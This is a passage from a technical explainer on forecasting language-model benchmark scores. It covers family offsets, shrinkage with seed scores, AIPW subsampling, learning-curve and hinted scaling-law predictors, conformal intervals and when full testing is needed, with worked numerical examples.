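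Dropping old models leaves less data, so keeping the old slope and re-estimating only the constant is usually safer. If s is the standard deviation of models around the line and d is how far the constant has moved, a constant estimated from n recent models has a smaller expected squared error than the old one once n exceeds (s/d)². Detecting the same shift with a statistical test takes about eight times as many models, so re-estimating the constant can improve predictions well before anyone can show that the relation has changed.

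Refitting on recent models assumes that the next model will resemble them. It doesn't help with the first model of a new kind, because there is no data from similar models to fit. It also fails if the curve bends above the range of the recent models. If the relation is still changing, the refitted line will always lag behind.

### A separate starting level for each family

A forecaster often has one or two small models from a new family and wants to predict a larger one. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, give each family its own starting level but make all families share the same slopes. For a model from family f with N parameters and D training tokens, the level of skill k is

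θ_k = α_fk + β_k1·ln N + β_k2·ln D + β_k3·ln N·ln D,

and the score on benchmark b is

score = γ_b + (1 − γ_b)·σ(Σ λ_bk·θ_k + c_b), with the sum over skills.

α_fk is the family's starting level, γ_b is the score from guessing, λ_bk is how much the benchmark depends on skill k, and c_b reflects how easy the benchmark is. Because N and D enter the formula separately, two models with the same training compute can get different predictions. Sloth requires only one model per family, while the observational scaling laws of Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto also give each family its own slope, which takes several models to estimate.

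On a test that depends on a single skill and can't be passed by guessing, if a family's 7-billion-parameter model scores 0.8 logits below what an average family would score at that size, Sloth also lowers its prediction for the family's 70-billion-parameter model by 0.8 logits.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on 12 benchmarks with data from 30 families. They counted base models and instruction-tuned models as separate families, so post-training can change the starting levels too. When they tested one version, they removed the other from the training data. Sloth's average errors were similar to or lower than those of a comparison model that used size and tokens.

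Sloth's weak point is its shared slopes. If a developer uses distillation for its small model but not for its large one, Sloth wrongly predicts the same advantage for both.

Cai and colleagues treat the starting levels as random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and estimate its spread from all the families. If a family has only one tested model, its estimated level lies between the level that best fits that model's scores and the average across families. A family with no tested models gets the average. In their framework, scores vary around a prediction μ with a variance of μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ_b). If φ_b is 24, the standard deviation is 10 points at a predicted score of 50% and 6 points at 90%. This lets a forecaster calculate prediction intervals for untested models.

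Those intervals are only as reliable as the assumed distribution. Cai and colleagues describe their families as a working grouping, not a random sample of all possible families. The first family trained with a new method could fall far outside the range of the earlier ones.

### Architecture and training data as inputs

Family terms show that a family is different but not why, so they can't be applied to another family with the same design. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, used the design as an input. They collected 92 open base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, released between 2019 and 2024. For each, they recorded details such as the number of layers, the type of attention, and the shares of web pages, code, books, reference works and academic text in the training data.

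Many developers don't publish those shares, so Liu and colleagues also estimated them from what the models write. They gave each model only a marker for the beginning of a text, let it generate 5,000 to 10,000 passages, and had another language model sort the passages by type. The estimated share of web text correlated strongly (0.92) with the true share where that was known.

On all 12 benchmarks, regressions with these extra features predicted scores better than those using only size and training tokens, with relative improvements of 3% to 28%. If this means a reduction in error, a typical miss of 10 points would fall to between 9.7 and 7.2. In the fitted models, 15% to 25% code in the training data appeared to be a reasonable compromise between language and programming tasks, and a larger share of web text seemed to be linked to lower truthfulness scores.

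Such a regression can adjust for a new design only if the earlier models already varied in the relevant feature. Liu and colleagues excluded mixture-of-experts models and all post-trained models, so their results can't correct predictions for sparsity, RLHF or reasoning training. They also sorted text into five main types, with no separate type for synthetic data. And because they didn't vary the features one at a time, as an experiment would, a feature may predict scores merely because good developers tend to choose it.

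Zeng and Papailiopoulos suggest extending BenchPress in a similar way. If a new model has no close match in the table of scores, published details of its architecture and data might help find the most similar older models.

### Seed scores and shrinkage

Once the new model exists, measuring a few of its scores requires fewer assumptions about its design. Suppose the forecaster in the two-benchmark example runs the model on three further tests, each with an established relation to X. The scores are 1.4, 0.3 and 0.7 logits below the values predicted from X, an average of 0.8, so the forecaster should lower the prediction for Y too.

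It should come down by less than 0.8, because part of that average is probably noise. Let τ² be the variance of the offsets among earlier families and σ² the variance of the noise in one seed residual. With n seed scores and an average residual of r̄, the best linear estimate of the offset is

offset = r̄ · nτ² / (nτ² + σ²).

If the two variances are equal and n is 3, the fraction is 3/4 and the estimated offset is −0.6. The predicted logit for Y falls from 1 to 0.4, and the predicted score falls from 73.1% to 59.9%. Statisticians call this method shrinkage because it pulls the estimated offset towards zero, the offset of an average family.

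The actual score is 50%, so the prediction is 9.9 points, or 0.4 logits, too high. Half of that miss in logits comes from shrinkage, which moved the offset from −0.8 to −0.6. The other half comes from the difference between the average of the three seed residuals, −0.8, and the residual on Y, −1. Without shrinkage, the prediction would have been closer, at 55.0%. But over many families, shrinkage with three seeds and equal variances lowers the expected squared error of the offset by a quarter.

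That advantage depends on τ² being right for the new model. If new kinds of model differ from the average much more than earlier families did, the formula shrinks the offset too much. With τ² four times as large as σ², the same seeds would give an offset of −0.74 and a prediction of 56.5%. More seeds reduce the shrinkage. When τ² equals σ², it falls from a half with one seed to a quarter with three and an eleventh with ten.

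A single offset works only if the change affects the seed tests and the target in the same way. If a new latent factor affects only the target, the seed residuals will be near zero and the prediction will stay wrong. At least one seed test should therefore resemble the target.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the five seed tests from which BenchPress best predicts a model's other scores. They chose GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles), which gave a median error of 3.93 points. A cheaper set of GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, MATH-500, AIME 2026 and the code-editing test Aider Polyglot had a median error of 4.55. Both figures count the seed scores as errors of zero, and the search used the same table of scores as the evaluation, so errors on new models are likely to be larger.

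Both sets lean towards reasoning and mathematics. They suit the models in the table, but predictions based on them could be too high for a model whose reasoning training raised its mathematics score and little else. Zeng and Papailiopoulos advise repeating the search whenever the table changes.

### Running part of the target test

A more expensive remedy is to test the new model on some of the target benchmark's questions. A random sample may be easier or harder than the whole test. Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which Zhang, Dorner and Hardt adapted to benchmarks, uses older models' answers to correct for that difference.

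1. Run the new model on n questions drawn at random from the benchmark's N questions.
2. Fit a ridge regression on those n questions. The inputs are the older models' results on each question, and the output is the new model's result.
3. Use the regression to predict the new model's result on all N questions, and average the predictions.
4. Add the average error, actual minus predicted, on the n questions that the new model answered.

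In symbols,

estimate = (average prediction on all N) + (average result on the n − average prediction on the n).

Inverse propensity weighting normally gives more weight to observations that were less likely to enter the sample. Here every question has the same chance, so the weights are equal.

Suppose benchmark Y has 200 questions and the new model answers 50 of them, getting 54% right. The predictions average 64% on those 50 questions and 60% on all 200, so the estimated score on the whole benchmark is 60 + (54 − 64), or 50%. The predictions are 10 points too high on the 50 questions, but if the error is the same across all 200, it cancels out. The predictions affect the estimate only through the difference between 64% and 60%, which suggests that the sample was four points easier than the whole test.

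As n grows, the estimate approaches the true score even if the predictions are poor. Good predictions reduce the estimate's variance by a fraction of up to ρ²/(1 + n/N), where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual results. On a very large benchmark, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the variance by 25% and the typical error by 13%.

When the new models were stronger than all the older ones, augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) with 50 questions beat random sampling on 18 of 19 benchmarks and reduced the error by 12.6% on average. With 200 questions, the reduction was only 2.3%, partly because that many already cover much of a small benchmark.

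Running only a few extra questions would achieve the same gains. The error of a random sample falls with the square root of its size, so a 12.6% reduction is equivalent to running about 65 questions instead of 50, and a 2.3% reduction to about 210 instead of 200. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt acknowledge that running more questions can be just as good, especially when the older models' answers are expensive to obtain. AIPW makes more sense when each question is expensive to run and the older models' answers are already on record.

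### Predictors for models still in training

Developers can make other corrections because they have access to unfinished models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (January 2026) replaces the fixed curve from loss to score with a small neural network called NeuNeu. NeuNeu predicts later accuracy in a training run from the accuracies measured so far, the compute between those measurements, and the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens. Its training data came from 144 pretraining runs with six model sizes and 24 bodies of text, each evaluated on 66 tasks.

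In the tests, NeuNeu predicted the rest of a new run from its first 20%. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. Some test runs came from unseen families. These were Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, 12 times as many as the largest model in the training data, and OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which combines attention with recurrent layers. On these families, the logistic curves' errors were about four times as large as on familiar kinds of run, and NeuNeu's advantage was greatest.

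The comparison gave the logistic curves one advantage, the true later loss, but they did not use the new run's early accuracies. NeuNeu did use these accuracies, which work much like seed scores, and a version of it without any token probabilities achieved about 90% of the improvement. But early accuracies weren't sufficient on their own, since a general-purpose network for extending learning curves also used them and did only about as well as the logistic curves. NeuNeu has been tested only on pretraining runs and classification tasks, so it is unclear whether it could predict the effects of reasoning training.

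#### Partial hints

Early scores are little use on a hard test if small models get almost everything wrong. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make such a test easier by adding part of a reference solution to the prompt. They either show the beginning of the solution or hide a random share of its words. With H as the share shown and C as the logarithm of compute or model size, they fit

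accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)),

where F is a floor and L and A are the lower and upper limits of the sigmoid. More help and more compute both move a model along the same curve. If β₁ is 1.5 for every tenfold increase in compute and β₂ is 6, showing a quarter of the solution is worth as much as ten times the compute. The forecaster fits the curve to small models at many hint levels, then sets H to 0 to predict a large model's ordinary score.

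A third version mixes the small model's token predictions with those of a stronger model that has seen the solution. Van Adrichem and colleagues used it to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs from models trained with at most 10²⁰. The prediction was within 3 points of the actual 25.9%, while an ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

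The ordinary curve was sometimes a very weak baseline. When it was fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models that scored near zero, it predicted almost 100% for a larger model that scored 12%. The main comparisons also left out cases where every model scored above zero and hints are less necessary.

Unlike NeuNeu, the hinted curves have not been tested on unseen families. Each was fitted to a family's small models and tested on that family's larger ones. A developer with a new training method would have to train several small models with it first, preferably more than once each. In the GSM8K experiment, the average error was 10.2 points with a single training run at most compute levels, compared with 3.3 when repeated runs were averaged. The method also needs reliable worked solutions, which may be hard to obtain for the most difficult tests.

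### Prediction intervals for a new kind of model

Forecasters also need to know how far off an adjusted prediction might be. BenchPress gives each prediction a reliability score, using a small neural network that estimates the size of the error. The network's inputs measure how much alternative predictors disagree and how much evidence there is, including the number of known scores and the correlation with the most similar model and benchmark. The median error was 1.83 points for the 20% of predictions rated most reliable, 3.10 for the top 60%, and about 4.6 for all predictions.

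Zeng and Papailiopoulos turn this score into intervals with conformal prediction. They divide each known error by its estimated size r and find the 90th percentile of the results, q. The 90% interval for a new prediction is the predicted score plus or minus q·r. These intervals were about 27 points wide, so even a good prediction can leave a lot of uncertainty.

Conformal prediction works for any error distribution as long as the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Suppose a forecaster has 99 old errors and sets the limit at the 90th smallest. The new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the limit. If new models tend to have larger errors, the new error is more likely to rank among the largest, and the 90% guarantee no longer holds.

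In the two-benchmark example, suppose prediction errors for older models are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. A 90% interval then extends 0.82 logits on either side of the prediction. For the original prediction of 73.1%, the interval runs from 54% to 86%, which excludes the actual score of 50%. If predictions for the new kind of model are one logit too high on average, with the same standard deviation, the intervals will contain only 36% of those models' actual scores.

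The three seed scores help here too. If the noise and the family offsets both have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the 90% interval around the adjusted prediction of 59.9% runs from 37% to 79%. The interval includes the actual score but is wide because the forecaster still doesn't know the exact offset or how Y will differ from the seeds.

BenchPress's intervals are calibrated on randomly hidden scores, so their 90% coverage applies to gaps in the existing table, not to later models. A forecaster could instead calibrate them on a backtest that predicts each model only from its predecessors, but this requires many models. With one error from each of the 27 models in the BenchPress backtest, a 90% interval would have to extend to the second-largest error, so one unusual model could change its width considerably. The guarantee also depends on the next model being no more unusual, compared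 with its predecessors, than those 27 were compared with theirs.

### When to run the test

A prediction is not enough when its interval includes scores that would lead to different decisions. If a developer requires a score of at least 55% on Y to release the new model, and the predicted interval is 37% to 79%, the developer can't decide from the prediction alone. Running 50 of Y's 200 questions gives a standard error of about 7 points, roughly half that of the adjusted prediction, and running all 200 reduces it to about 3.5.

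BenchPress ranked 92.1% of model pairs correctly when their true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, but only 83.8% across all pairs that weren't tied. It is therefore better at ruling out weak candidates than at choosing between the best two.

Predictions can help evaluators decide which expensive tests to run first. A multiple-choice test is often cheap enough to run without much thought, but van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at a UK AI Security Institute cyberattack exercise costs $3,000 to $5,000 for a leading model. Predictions are a poor substitute for tests of dangerous capabilities, because evaluators need to find any score that is much higher than expected.

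The first model trained in a new way should normally be tested on the full benchmark, since there are no similar models to check the interval against. Its results also help forecast the scores of later models of that kind. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that running a benchmark can reveal where a model fails and whether it may have seen the questions before, which a predicted score cannot show.
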